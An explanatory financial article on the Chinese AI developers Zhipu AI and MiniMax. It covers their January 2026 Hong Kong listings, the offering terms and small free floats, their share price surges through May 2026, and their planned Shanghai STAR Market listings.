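# MiniMax and Zhipu AI: from Hong Kong listings to planned Shanghai listings in 2026

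## The two companies and the two stock markets

Zhipu AI and MiniMax are rival Chinese developers of large language models, the AI systems that write text and code in chatbots, coding assistants and similar software. They went public in Hong Kong a day apart, Zhipu on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax on 9 January. By the end of May, both had taken the first formal step towards also listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies.

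That first step is an agreement for "tutoring", the period in which a securities firm prepares a company to apply for a mainland listing. Zhipu first registered for tutoring in April 2025. In February 2026 it made a new arrangement with Guotai Haitong and CICC, according to Ng's Bloomberg report, *Chinese AI app Zhipu plans Shanghai float after soaring 320%*. MiniMax signed with CITIC Securities on 29 May, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026).

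Neither company had shares trading in Shanghai in mid-October 2026. By then Zhipu had finished its pre-IPO tutoring but MiniMax had not, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026), on the financial portal East Money. Both companies' share prices jumped on the morning of 4 December. 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), in the newspaper National Business Daily, still mentioned only their Hong Kong shares.

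### Zhipu

Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu with his technical team in June 2019, according to the business news site Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). The company built on research by the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua's computer science department, according to the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Zhipu's chairman is Liu Debing.

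Zhipu AI listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology (stock code 2513) and uses the brand Z.ai abroad. In June 2026 it proposed changing its registered English name to match the brand, according to DoNews' *智谱*. The new name, Z.AI Co., Ltd., appears at the top of its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

Zhipu's main products are the GLM models. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and Zhipu built it for long tasks such as programming. Customers can run GLM models on their own servers or use them through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the models over the internet. Zhipu also sells a subscription for programmers. It cost as little as 20 yuan a month at the time of the Hong Kong listing and had 150,000 paying developers in 184 countries, according to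 CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international service. CGTN also reported that Zhipu had 12,000 business clients, including five of China's ten largest internet companies.

Zhipu has always sold to businesses and developers, but what they pay for has changed very quickly. In February 2026, the brokerage GF Securities (广发证券) still described Zhipu in *智谱（02513.HK）* (2026) as earning more than 80% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own systems. Internet and technology firms had accounted for over half of that business from 2022 to 2024. In the first half of 2026, most revenue came from the online service instead. The open platform and API brought in 825 million yuan, or 86.5% of revenue, up from 15.2% a year earlier, according to The Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* (2026). Revenue from general-purpose models for large organisations fell by more than half,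 to 67 million yuan. Software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for the same kind of customer brought in another 55.6 million yuan.

Zhipu's earlier revenue came mostly from China. CGTN reported that the overseas share was 11.6% in the first half of 2025, much of it from Southeast Asia, where Zhipu was also offering to help governments build national AI systems. That figure predates the surge in online sales, so it is a poor guide to where Zhipu's customers are in 2026.

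### MiniMax

MiniMax is a Shanghai company founded by Yan Junjie, its chairman and chief executive. Yan was a vice president of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for image recognition (TechNode, 2026). Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* dates the founding to December 2021, while China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* gives 2022. The company's backers include the internet groups Alibaba and Tencent and the game developer miHoYo.

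MiniMax built much of its early business on apps for the public, whereas Zhipu began with corporate installations. Talkie lets users talk to AI characters, Xingye is a similar app for the Chinese market, and Hailuo AI generates video. MiniMax also develops the models behind these apps and sells access to them through its Open Platform. On 1 June 2026, three days after signing the tutoring agreement, it launched M3, a model for coding and other long tasks. M3 is open-weight, so others can download and run it themselves.

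According to MiniMax's own figures, which China Daily reported around the same time, about 300 million people had used the company's products, and it had more than a million business and developer customers, five times as many as six months earlier.

The revenue figures show the same turn. In the first half of 2025 consumer products such as Talkie and Hailuo supplied 69.7% of revenue, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). A year later they supplied 36.6%. They had not shrunk; their revenue doubled, from $21.2 million to $42.6 million. But revenue from the Open Platform and other business services grew eightfold in the same period, from $9.2 million to $73.9 million. Analysts had not expected this so soon. Around the start of June their forecasts for the whole of 2026 still had consumer products ahead, at $123 million against $96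 million, as Lin, in *MiniMax explores Star Market listing after Hong Kong debut*, reported. (The business line is not purely business, since MiniMax attributes part of its growth to individuals who pay for the platform.)

MiniMax also earns far more abroad than Zhipu, judging by Zhipu's older figures. More than 70% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue came from international markets, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The share fell to 60.8% in the first half of 2026, because sales in mainland China grew more than fivefold while sales elsewhere roughly tripled.

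Zhipu and MiniMax now both get most of their revenue from people and firms that pay to use a model, often for programming, so an investor choosing between their shares is largely comparing two sellers of the same service. The usual contrast, in which Zhipu serves companies and MiniMax entertains consumers, describes 2025 better than 2026. The companies differ more clearly in legal structure: Zhipu is a mainland Chinese joint stock company, while MiniMax runs its business from Shanghai through a Hong Kong-listed company incorporated in the Cayman Islands, some of whose shares carry more votes than others.

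### A shares, H shares and Stock Connect

A shares are shares traded in yuan on mainland Chinese exchanges. Mainland residents and institutions are the main buyers. Because China restricts the movement of money across its border, foreigners can buy A shares only with a qualified investor licence or through a trading link called Stock Connect.

The STAR Market, which opened in 2019, also requires individual investors to have at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts and two years of trading experience. Those who don't meet both requirements can invest only through a fund.

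An H share is a Hong Kong-traded share of a company incorporated in mainland China. H shares trade in Hong Kong dollars, and investors from most of the world can buy them through an ordinary broker. Zhipu's Hong Kong shares are H shares. MiniMax's are not, because its listed company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. This makes almost no difference to investors trading the shares in Hong Kong, but Shanghai applies additional rules to companies from outside the mainland.

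A company with a dual listing has shares trading both in Hong Kong and on a mainland exchange. The Chinese press calls this "A+H" and often applies the label loosely to companies like MiniMax too. Zhipu plans to issue new A shares in Shanghai while its H shares continue trading in Hong Kong. In its 31 May announcement, MiniMax described only a preliminary proposal to explore issuing yuan shares and warned that any firm plan would need further approvals, Lin reported.

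Stock Connect links the two markets, which remain separate. Since 2014, it has let mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares from an official list, through their own brokers and in yuan. Individuals need at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts to take part. Investors in Hong Kong can use it to buy many A shares, but only professional institutions can buy those on the STAR Market.

Because the thresholds match, a Shanghai listing would not open either company to small savers, who fall short on both routes. The bigger change would be for institutions, since many mainland funds invest only or mainly in A shares. *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速*, in Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报), reports a version of this argument from investment bankers. They said that the mainland market has long-term investors, from the national social security fund to industrial funds, and that a dual listing would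 let an AI developer raise money from them as well as from international investors in Hong Kong. They also thought that mainland investors value good AI companies more highly. Bankers earn fees from listings, so they have reason to be encouraging, but price differences between the two markets are fairly common.

An A share and an H share in the same company carry the same claim on profits and normally the same vote, but they can trade at different prices because investors cannot exchange one for the other. If they could, traders would buy the cheaper share, convert it and sell it in the other market until the gap closed. Anyone who buys an H share through Stock Connect has to sell it in Hong Kong. Each price therefore depends on how much money the buyers in that market have, what else they could buy with it, and how many of the company's shares are available there. Mainland savers have a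 limited choice of investments abroad, while a fund manager in Hong Kong can compare a Chinese AI company with American ones and may want a discount for currency or political risk.

To compare the two prices, an investor first has to put them into one currency:

A-share premium = (A-share price in yuan ÷ H-share price converted into yuan) − 1

Suppose a company's H share costs HK$100 and a Hong Kong dollar is worth 0.86 yuan. The H share then costs 86 yuan. If the A share trades at 107.5 yuan, the premium is 107.5 ÷ 86 − 1, or 25%.

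Mainland shares usually trade at a premium to the same company's Hong Kong shares, sometimes a large one. The chipmaker SMIC, another Cayman Islands company, has had shares in both cities since 2020, and for years investors in Shanghai have paid far more for them than investors in Hong Kong. But after the battery maker CATL added a Hong Kong listing to its mainland one in 2025, its H shares traded above its A shares. A Shanghai listing would give Zhipu or MiniMax a second share price, and investors could not tell from the Hong Kong price alone whether it would be higher.

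### Dates

The table compares the two companies' steps. The date of the Zhipu shareholders' vote comes from the company's 7 July statement, which 可 (2026) reported for National Business Daily in *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*. Lock-ups are periods after a listing when certain holders may not sell their shares. Chan (2026) wrote on 7 July, in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, that lock-ups on both companies' shares were about to end. The technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) gives 9 July as the date for MiniMax in *解禁时刻开启，但MiniMax还没到“验牌”时刻*.

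| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Registers for tutoring | |
| 8 January 2026 | Starts trading in Hong Kong | |
| 9 January 2026 | | Starts trading in Hong Kong |
| February 2026 | Makes new tutoring arrangement | |
| March 2026 | | Share price peaks |
| 29 May 2026 | | Signs tutoring agreement |
| 31 May 2026 | | Announces preliminary STAR Market proposal |
| 1 June 2026 | Board approves A-share plan | |
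| 17 June 2026 | Tutoring reaches acceptance stage | |
| 22 June 2026 | Shareholders approve A-share plan; share price peaks | |
| 7 July 2026 | Denies withdrawing from tutoring | |
| Early July 2026 | Lock-ups end | Lock-ups end (9 July) |
| 13 October 2026 | | Second tutoring period ends |
| 4 December 2026 | Shares up 20% in morning trading | Shares up 48% in morning trading |

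## How each company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026

### Zhipu's first plan was Shanghai

Zhipu first set out to list in mainland China. In March 2025 it became a joint stock company, a legal form that lets a Chinese company sell shares to the public. Lv (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring* that by 15 April Zhipu had registered for tutoring with the Beijing office of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national securities regulator. The investment bank CICC was to prepare Zhipu for the application.

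Three months later, Zhipu was considering moving its IPO to Hong Kong and selling about $300 million in shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025), which cited unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. New listings in Hong Kong had surged that year, as KrASIA's *Zhipu AI mulls Hong Kong IPO shift* (2025) noted, but Zhipu had not yet decided whether to move.

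Zhipu's reason for choosing Hong Kong is less certain. It turned there after the CSRC gave it no feedback on its mainland proposal, according to an AI-generated summary on the page of Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). That is weaker evidence than a statement from Zhipu or the regulator, and a lack of feedback doesn't mean the CSRC rejected the proposal. Zhipu was already considering Hong Kong in July, only three months after the regulator received its tutoring papers, so impatience may not fully explain the move.

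Hong Kong's busy market and Zhipu's rapid spending were both likely reasons for the company to list there, though these motives are inferred. Citing Zhipu's own figures, CGTN reported research and development costs of 1.59 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, eight times revenue, and cash of 2.55 billion yuan. At that rate, the cash would have covered less than ten months of research and development. Losses alone did not rule out Shanghai, because the STAR Market admits some unprofitable companies. On 1 June 2026, less than five months after the Hong Kong listing, Zhipu's board approved a plan to list there.

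### How a loss-making company can list in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong exchange normally wants to see profits or substantial sales. Under Rule 8.05 of its listing rules, a company has to pass one of three tests:

- profits of at least HK$80 million over three years
- revenue of at least HK$500 million in the latest year, a market value of at least HK$2 billion and at least HK$100 million of cash from operations over three years
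- revenue of at least HK$500 million in the latest year and a market value of at least HK$4 billion

Neither company could pass any of them, because both were losing money and their revenue was too small. In 2024 Zhipu had revenue of 312.4 million yuan (roughly HK$340 million), and MiniMax had $30.5 million (about HK$238 million).

Both therefore used Chapter 18C, a route that the exchange opened in 2023 for "specialist technology" companies in fields such as AI, chips and new energy. MiniMax said in its listing document that it chose this route because it could not meet the three tests in Rule 8.05, and Zhipu gave the same reason. MiniMax confirmed the route in its annual report after the listing.

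Chapter 18C asks for other evidence in place of profits. A company has to spend heavily on research, and experienced technology investors must have put substantial money into it well before it applies. It also has to reach a minimum market value, which depends on its revenue. A "commercial" company, with revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest audited year, needs to be worth HK$4 billion. A "pre-commercial" company, with less revenue than that, needs to be worth HK$8 billion. (The exchange has temporarily lowered both figures, from HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion.)

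Zhipu had enough revenue to count as a commercial company. MiniMax's revenue was about 5% below the threshold, so it listed as pre-commercial. The P in its short name at listing, which the Hong Kong financial site etnet gives as MINIMAX-WP, marks that status. Each company was worth about HK$51 billion at its offer price, so both met the minimum value. The classification matters more to founders, who ordinarily have to keep their shares for two years after a pre-commercial listing and one year after a commercial one.

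The W in MiniMax's short name stands for weighted voting rights. Each Class B share carries ten votes on most matters, while each Class A share, the kind that trades in Hong Kong, carries one. Yan Junjie, the founder, has 74.1 million Class B shares. Based on MiniMax's share counts, he owned about a quarter of the company after the listing but controlled more than 70% of the votes on most matters. Zhipu's founders have no such arrangement. Lv reported that Tang Jie, Liu Debing and their allied shareholders had almost 37% of the votes in April 2025, and the sale of new shares reduced that percentage.

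### The terms of the two offerings

The offerings were close in size and almost simultaneous. Zhipu took applications from the Hong Kong public from 30 December to 5 January, and MiniMax from 31 December to 6 January. Zhipu fixed its price in advance, while MiniMax set a range of HK$151 to HK$165 and sold its shares at the top price.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per share | HK$116.2 | HK$165 |
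| Shares sold | 37.4 million | 29.2 million |
| Money raised | HK$4.35 billion (about $558 million) | HK$4.82 billion (about $619 million) |
| Company's value at the offer price | About HK$51 billion | About HK$51 billion |
| Cornerstone investors | 11, buying HK$2.98 billion | 14, buying HK$2.72 billion |
| Cornerstone share of the offering | About 69% | About 56% |
| Public demand | 1,159 times the shares first set aside | 1,837 times the shares first set aside |
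| First-day close | HK$131.5, up 13% | HK$345, up 109% |
| Main planned use of the money | 70% on research and development | About 90% on research and development |

Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters, gives Zhipu's price, share count and value. Linklaters (2026), which advised Zhipu, gives the money raised and the total from cornerstone investors. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO* gives MiniMax's price and proceeds.

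Reported values for the two companies differ slightly, mostly because they count different numbers of shares. Caixin Global (2025) valued Zhipu at HK$51.8 billion, about HK$0.7 billion more than the table, which leaves out both companies' over-allotment options. The difference matches Zhipu's option, which allowed the underwriters to sell up to 15% more shares than the basic offering. Caixin Global (2026) valued MiniMax at HK$50.4 billion at the top of the price range, when the plan was to sell 25.4 million shares. MiniMax then used a separate option to add 3.8 million shares to the offering, which brings its value to about HK$51 billion.

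The figures for public demand overstate how many shares people wanted, because Hong Kong applicants often borrow from their brokers and ask for far more shares than they expect to receive. The figures also compare applications with only the shares first set aside for the Hong Kong public, which were 5% of each offering. Zhipu set aside 1.87 million shares, worth HK$217 million, and received applications for 1,159 times that amount, or about HK$252 billion, almost five times the value of the whole company. For MiniMax, borrowed orders alone came to more than HK$253 billion, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times*. Demand from professional investors is a more reliable guide, and for Zhipu CGTN put it at about 15 times the shares offered to them.

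Most people who applied for the minimum number of shares got none. Zhipu's public offering was subscribed more than 50 times, which raised the public portion to 20% of the offering, or about 7.5 million shares, under the terms in its formal notice. But someone who applied for the minimum of 100 Zhipu shares still had only a 5% chance of getting them, according to etnet. For MiniMax's minimum of 20 shares, the chance was 2.81%.

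American investors could take part only in MiniMax's offering, which allowed sales to large institutions in the United States. Zhipu sold only outside the country and excluded US investors as defined by a January 2025 American rule that restricts investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. That same month, the US Commerce Department separately put Zhipu on its restricted trade list, which limits what American firms can sell to the company. Zhipu objected that the accusations had no factual basis.

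Both companies planned to spend most of the money they raised on developing models. Zhipu set aside 70% for research and development (China Daily, 2026), and MiniMax set aside about 90% (Liao, 2025). MiniMax's Cayman Islands lawyers, Maples Group (2026), describe a five-year spending plan.

Neither sum was large compared with what the companies were already spending. Zhipu spent about $228 million on research and development (R&D) in the first half of 2025, so $558 million would have covered about 15 months at that pace. MiniMax spent $180.3 million on R&D in the first nine months of 2025. At that pace, its $619 million would have lasted about two and a half years, half the length of its plan. These estimates ignore revenue and existing cash, but they also ignore any growth in spending, and MiniMax had told investors to expect further growth in 2026.

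### Cornerstone investors and the shares left to trade

Before a Hong Kong offering opens, a cornerstone investor agrees to buy a fixed amount of shares at the offer price. The company guarantees the allocation and names the investor in its prospectus. In return, the investor accepts a lock-up, a period when it can't sell the shares, usually six months. This assures the company that much of the offering will sell, and other investors may see a well-known cornerstone investor as a sign of quality.

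Zhipu's cornerstone investors were largely Chinese institutions. They included state-owned capital from Beijing, according to CGTN. Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments* also lists Taikang Life Insurance and GF Fund Management. MiniMax's cornerstone investors included Alibaba, an existing backer, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund. MiniMax's cornerstone commitments totaled $349 million, according to Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* (2025).

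Because these investors could not sell at first, far fewer shares were available to trade than the size of the offerings suggests. The number left over is easy to work out:

Shares left for other buyers = shares sold − (cornerstone money ÷ offer price)

Zhipu's cornerstone investors spent HK$2.98 billion on about 25.6 million shares at HK$116.2 each, leaving 11.8 million of the 37.4 million on sale. MiniMax's cornerstone investors bought about 16.5 million shares, leaving 12.7 million. They had committed fixed sums of money, so they would have taken about 65% of the offering instead of 56% if MiniMax had not enlarged it.

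Zhipu had about 440 million shares after the listing, so the 11.8 million were less than 3% of the company. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) lists 215.7 million H shares, less than half of the total, and the rest could not trade in Hong Kong. Most of the H shares belonged to investors from before the offering, whom Chinese company law bars from selling for a year after a listing.

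MiniMax's 12.7 million shares were about 4% of the company. Hong Kong's rules also locked up the shares of its founders and some early backers, but that 4% is a minimum, because any other early investors who were free to sell would have added to it. The over-allotment options could also add a few million shares to each total.

When so few shares trade, a modest amount of buying can move the price a lot, and the new price applies to every share in the company. Zhipu's 13% rise on its first day added about HK$6.7 billion to its market value, although other investors had paid only HK$1.4 billion for their shares in the offering. A price set this way is a poor guide to what the large holders could get if they all tried to sell. It can also fall quickly once lock-ups end, as they began to do in July.

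### The first day of trading

Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January at HK$120, dipped below the offer price and recovered to HK$126 by late morning, Caixin Global reported. They closed at HK$131.5, which valued the company at about HK$57.9 billion.

MiniMax shares closed up 109% the next day, according to Yu in *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*. 东方财富网 gives the closing price as HK$345. At that price, MiniMax was worth about HK$107 billion, almost twice as much as Zhipu, although the two companies had been level in value at their offer prices.

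The shortage of tradable shares helps explain why prices rose so easily, but not why MiniMax rose much more than Zhipu, which had a smaller proportion of its stock available. Demand for MiniMax's shares must have been stronger. MiniMax received more applications for shares from the public, could sell shares to American institutions and had consumer apps that investors could try. It also listed second, after Zhipu's successful debut. The trading figures are not enough to determine which of these factors explains the difference.

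### The case for staying private

Some of their rivals saw no need to list. On 31 December 2025, the day MiniMax opened its offering, Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin, a former student of Tang Jie, argued in a letter to his staff that private markets were still the more efficient source of money for AI start-ups, according to Caixin Global's summary. Moonshot, an AI developer based in Beijing, had just raised more than $500 million from private investors and had over 10 billion yuan in cash.

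Yang had good financial reasons to keep his company private. It had raised almost as much as Zhipu was about to, and had roughly four times the cash that CGTN reported for Zhipu. A private company negotiates with a few investors, does not have to publish its losses twice a year, and does not risk selling its shares too cheaply to the public. The shares that MiniMax sold for HK$4.82 billion were worth about HK$10.1 billion by the end of their first day, and the difference of HK$5.3 billion went to the buyers. MiniMax could probably have charged more than HK$165 a share, though it might have found few buyers at the closing price of HK$345.

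Yang was also defending his decision not to list, in a letter to employees who might have wondered about it. Private money is efficient for a start-up as long as investors keep offering it on good terms, and Zhipu had already completed 15 private funding rounds by April 2025. A listing lets early investors sell once their lock-ups end. It also lets the company raise more money within days when its share price is high, without persuading new private backers each time.

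## How far the shares had risen by 29 May 2026, and why

MiniMax's shares closed at HK$840 on 29 May, the day the company signed its tutoring agreement. That price made the company worth HK$264 billion ($33.7 billion), according to Zhang, in *AI firm MiniMax prepares for mainland China listing after shares surge*. MiniMax had sold its shares for HK$165 in January, so the gain was:

(840 ÷ 165) − 1 = 4.09, or 409%

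Zhang rounds this gain to 400%, and other reports call it "fourfold". The price itself was 5.1 times the offer price, and it is easy to confuse the gain with the price multiple. On 1 June the shares fell to HK$708, which Liu (2026), in *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese 'AI Tiger' Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai*, described as "four times more" than the offer price. It was 4.3 times the offer price, a gain of 329%.

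Some reports said Zhipu's shares had risen twelvefold by 29 May. With an offer price of HK$116.2, that could mean either a price of about HK$1,394 (12 times the offer price) or one of about HK$1,511 (a 1,200% gain). Both figures fit the prices around that date. Zhipu closed at HK$1,282 a week earlier, 11 times the offer price, and briefly touched HK$1,993 on 28 or 29 May. On 2 June, RTHK's *Zhipu joins Shanghai listing race as AI appetite booms* (2026), a Reuters report, put the rise at more than ten times the offer price. "Twelvefold" is therefore plausible as a rough figure for the close, and would mean that the shares ended 29 May between 24% and 30% below their high.

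Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026) gives a much larger gain of "nearly 1,600%", measured around that high. HK$1,993 is 1,615% above the offer price and 1,561% above HK$120, the price at which trading opened in January, so Caixin may have counted from the opening price. The article dates the high to Thursday, 28 May, but Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026), published two weeks later, dates it to 29 May.

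Comparing Zhipu's 1,600% rise with MiniMax's 400% exaggerates the difference between them, because Zhipu's figure is based on a momentary high and MiniMax's on a closing price. MiniMax's shares reached a record HK$1,330 in March, 706% above their offer price.

| Date | Zhipu | Multiple of offer price | MiniMax | Multiple of offer price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price | HK$116.2 | 1.0 | HK$165 | 1.0 |
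| First-day close | HK$131.5 | 1.1 | HK$345 | 2.1 |
| 13 February | HK$492 (high) | 4.2 | | |
| 12 March | HK$555.5 (close) | 4.8 | | |
| 18 March | | | HK$1,330 (record) | 8.1 |
| 22 May | HK$1,282 (close) | 11.0 | | |
| 28 or 29 May | HK$1,993 (high) | 17.2 | | |
| 29 May | | | HK$840 (close) | 5.1 |

### Zhipu's rise from January to May

Zhipu's share price doubled before the company released the model to which later reports attribute the rally. CICC, an underwriter of the listing, bought 722,600 shares at about HK$116 and made the last of those purchases on the first day of trading, according to Zhipu's announcement of 4 February. These were "stabilising" purchases, which underwriters may make in the first weeks after a listing to stop the price falling below the offer price. CICC then sold all the shares at between HK$190.70 and HK$262, with the last sale on 2 February at HK$246.40.

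Zhipu's shares more than doubled again in the week to 13 February, rising about 120% to HK$492, according to Bloomberg's *Zhipu's 120% surge in HK highlights China's new AI market favorites* (2026). MiniMax rose about 40% in the same week, while the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong, barely moved. On 12 February, Zhipu had released GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), up from 355 billion in the previous version, according to *智谱冲击3000港元大关 大模型第一股跻身万亿港元市值俱乐部 暴涨时刻将迎首轮压力测试* (曾, 2026). GLM-5 ranked first among open models on the comparison site Artificial Analysis. Zhipu also raised the price of its coding subscription for programmers by 30%.

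The price increase probably mattered to investors as much as the model did. Chinese AI companies had been undercutting one another, and a company that can charge 30% more without losing customers earns more from the same amount of computing. Zhipu does not seem to have lost many customers. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published later in March, puts the number of paying developers at 242,000, up from the 150,000 CGTN reported around the time of the listing.

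Bloomberg mentions two other possible influences. Zhipu had just hired advisers for a Shanghai listing, and investors were expecting a new model from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose release a year earlier had set off a rush into the country's AI shares. By then Zhipu was already trading above JPMorgan's year-end price target of HK$400.

曾 also reports a one-day rise of 42.72% on 12 February, but the date cannot be right. He says the rise took the company's value above HK$320 billion, which requires a share price of nearly HK$720, but on 13 February Bloomberg gave the record as HK$492. The jump must have come between then and 12 March, when Google Finance's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd* showed a high of HK$725 and a closing price of HK$555.50, down almost 9% on the day.

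Between then and 21 May the price rose by about 80%, to roughly HK$1,010. The annual results, published during this period, showed revenue up 132% to 724 million yuan, but losses also grew. No single announcement accounts for the two-month rise.

On 22 May the shares rose another 26.9% after Zhipu released a faster version of its coding model. The new version, GLM-5.1-highspeed, produces 400 tokens a second, according to *China's Zhipu AI Hits Record High After Launching API* (Lv, 2026). Speed matters in programming because one task can involve dozens of requests to the model, each adding a delay. Only selected business clients could use the new version, yet the day's rise added about HK$121 billion to Zhipu's market value, some 145 times its 2025 revenue. Within another week the shares had risen by more than 50% again, to the high of HK$1,993.

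### MiniMax's earlier peak

MiniMax's shares made their biggest gains earlier. They doubled on their first day of trading and reached a record HK$1,330 on 18 March, Liu reported. The same month, the company published its first results since listing, with 2025 revenue up 159% to $79 million. By 29 May the shares had fallen 37% from their record.

Zhipu overtook MiniMax in market value during the spring. MiniMax was worth roughly HK$418 billion at its March record, and Zhipu had been worth about HK$248 billion a few days earlier. On 22 May Zhipu was worth HK$570 billion, more than twice MiniMax's value on 29 May.

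MiniMax's share price fell even though its business did not shrink. Its co-founder Yun Yeyi said in late May that annual recurring revenue (current subscription and similar income, projected over a year) had more than doubled in two months. The plan to list in Shanghai did little to raise the price. The shares rose 0.4% on the day MiniMax signed the tutoring agreement, and fell almost 16% on the first trading day after it announced the plan. Some investors may have bought earlier in the hope of a Shanghai listing, but the confirmation did not attract more buyers.

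### How a small free float magnifies price moves

A company's free float is the shares available to trade, excluding those that holders cannot or will not sell. 国际投行研究报告 (2026), an account on East Money's blogging platform, puts Zhipu's early float at 11.74 million shares, or 2.67% of the company, and attributes much of the share price's rise and later fall to the float's small size. The post is partly AI-generated, but its figures agree with Zhipu's allotment results, which show that cornerstone investors took 25,681,600 of the 37,419,500 shares on sale, leaving 11,737,900. Zhipu warned in the same document that even small trades could move the price sharply because so few shareholders held so much of the stock.

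The float soon grew. The underwriters used their over-allotment option in full, and the 5,612,900 extra shares began trading on 9 February. That raised the float to about 17.35 million shares, or 3.9% of the company. 曾 arrives at the same number by another route: he says that the July unlocking of the cornerstone investors' shares would enlarge the float by about 148%, which implies 17.35 million beforehand. (Some of these shares may have been trading from the start. The extra shares went to make up deliveries to buyers who had agreed to wait, and if those buyers were cornerstone investors, who could not sell anyway, other buyers already had theirs in January.)

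Official figures can make the float look much larger than it was. Zhipu's allotment results give a "public float" of 46.73% of the company, because that measure depends on who owns the Hong Kong-listed shares (H shares) and includes many that their owners could not yet sell. A report by 阎, 崔 and colleagues (2026) for the brokerage CSC Financial counted all 215.7 million H shares as tradable and valued them at HK$34.2 billion. At the same share price, the 11.74 million shares that investors could trade were worth less than HK$1.9 billion.

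Suppose, for example, that Zhipu's shares trade at HK$200. The float of 11.74 million shares is then worth HK$2.35 billion, and the whole company is worth HK$88 billion. Some investors want to buy HK$235 million of shares (about $30 million), a tenth of the float. Most holders are content to keep their shares, so the buyers have to offer more. If buying 1% of the float raises the price by 1%, the price rises 10% to HK$220, and the company's market value goes up by HK$8.8 billion, about 37 times what the investors spent.

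More generally:

Rise in market value ÷ money spent ≈ k × (all shares ÷ shares in the float)

Here k is the percentage by which the price rises when investors buy 1% of the float. The value of 1 in the example is an assumption; k would be lower if many holders were keen to sell and higher if few were. For Zhipu at its listing, the fraction in brackets was 37.5.

If half of the company's shares could trade, the fraction would be 2. The same HK$235 million would buy about half a percent of the float, and with k still at 1 the company's value would rise by HK$0.47 billion instead of HK$8.8 billion. Modest selling from a small float can also take billions off a company's market value, even when investors withdraw far less than that.

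The shares traded heavily despite the small float. 阎 and colleagues report that an average of 12.2 million shares traded each day over about a week after the listing, slightly more than the whole early float. The first days after a listing are usually the busiest, but many of the people setting the price were still clearly traders who held the shares for hours or days. By mid-March average trading had dropped to 3.3 million shares a day, about a fifth of the enlarged float.

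MiniMax's float was slightly larger, at least 12.7 million shares at the listing. The market value in Zhang's report implies a total of roughly 314 million shares, over 4 million more than at the listing, which suggests that MiniMax's underwriters also used their option in full. The minimum float would then be about 17 million shares, or 5% of the company.

### Weighing the explanations

A small float makes price moves bigger in either direction, so it does not by itself explain why Zhipu's shares rose. The float was smallest on the first day, when the shares rose only 13%. The over-allotment option then increased it by 48% on the Monday of the week in which the price more than doubled. If a shortage of tradable shares alone were driving the rise, that increase should have slowed it. Demand for the shares must have grown sharply that week, and the obvious candidates for the cause are GLM-5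 and the higher subscription price.

Revenue growth better explains why investors wanted the shares, but it doesn't explain the sizes of the two gains. MiniMax's revenue grew faster than Zhipu's in 2025, yet MiniMax's shares rose much less. Investors care more about future revenue, and Zhipu's grew faster in the first half of 2026. It was about five times that of a year earlier, while MiniMax's was nearly four times, so buyers in May who expected very fast growth were right.

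But MiniMax's share price had risen to 5.1 times the offer price by then, close to the increase in its revenue, whereas Zhipu's was at 11 times on 22 May and higher a week later. The offer prices in January must already have allowed for some growth, so justifying even MiniMax's gain would take more growth than the business had yet delivered, and justifying Zhipu's would take much more.

The general rise in technology shares explains little of either company's gain. Mainland China's STAR 50 index was up between 22% and 30% for the year around the end of May, depending on the report, and Zhang describes record prices in New York, Seoul and Taipei. A 30% rise would have taken Zhipu from HK$116.2 to about HK$150.

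Another kind of scarcity probably mattered more, as investors who wanted to own a Chinese developer of large language models without also buying into a shopping or gaming business like Alibaba's or Tencent's had these two shares to choose from. JPMorgan made them its top picks partly because they were independent developers. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the private bank Union Bancaire Privée, told Bloomberg that individual investors were interested because the two were among the first such companies to list. This explanation fits the week in February when both shares soared and the wider technology index did not. It fits MiniMax's fall in the spring less well, because the company was just as unusual in May as in March, yet its shares had lost more than a third of their value.

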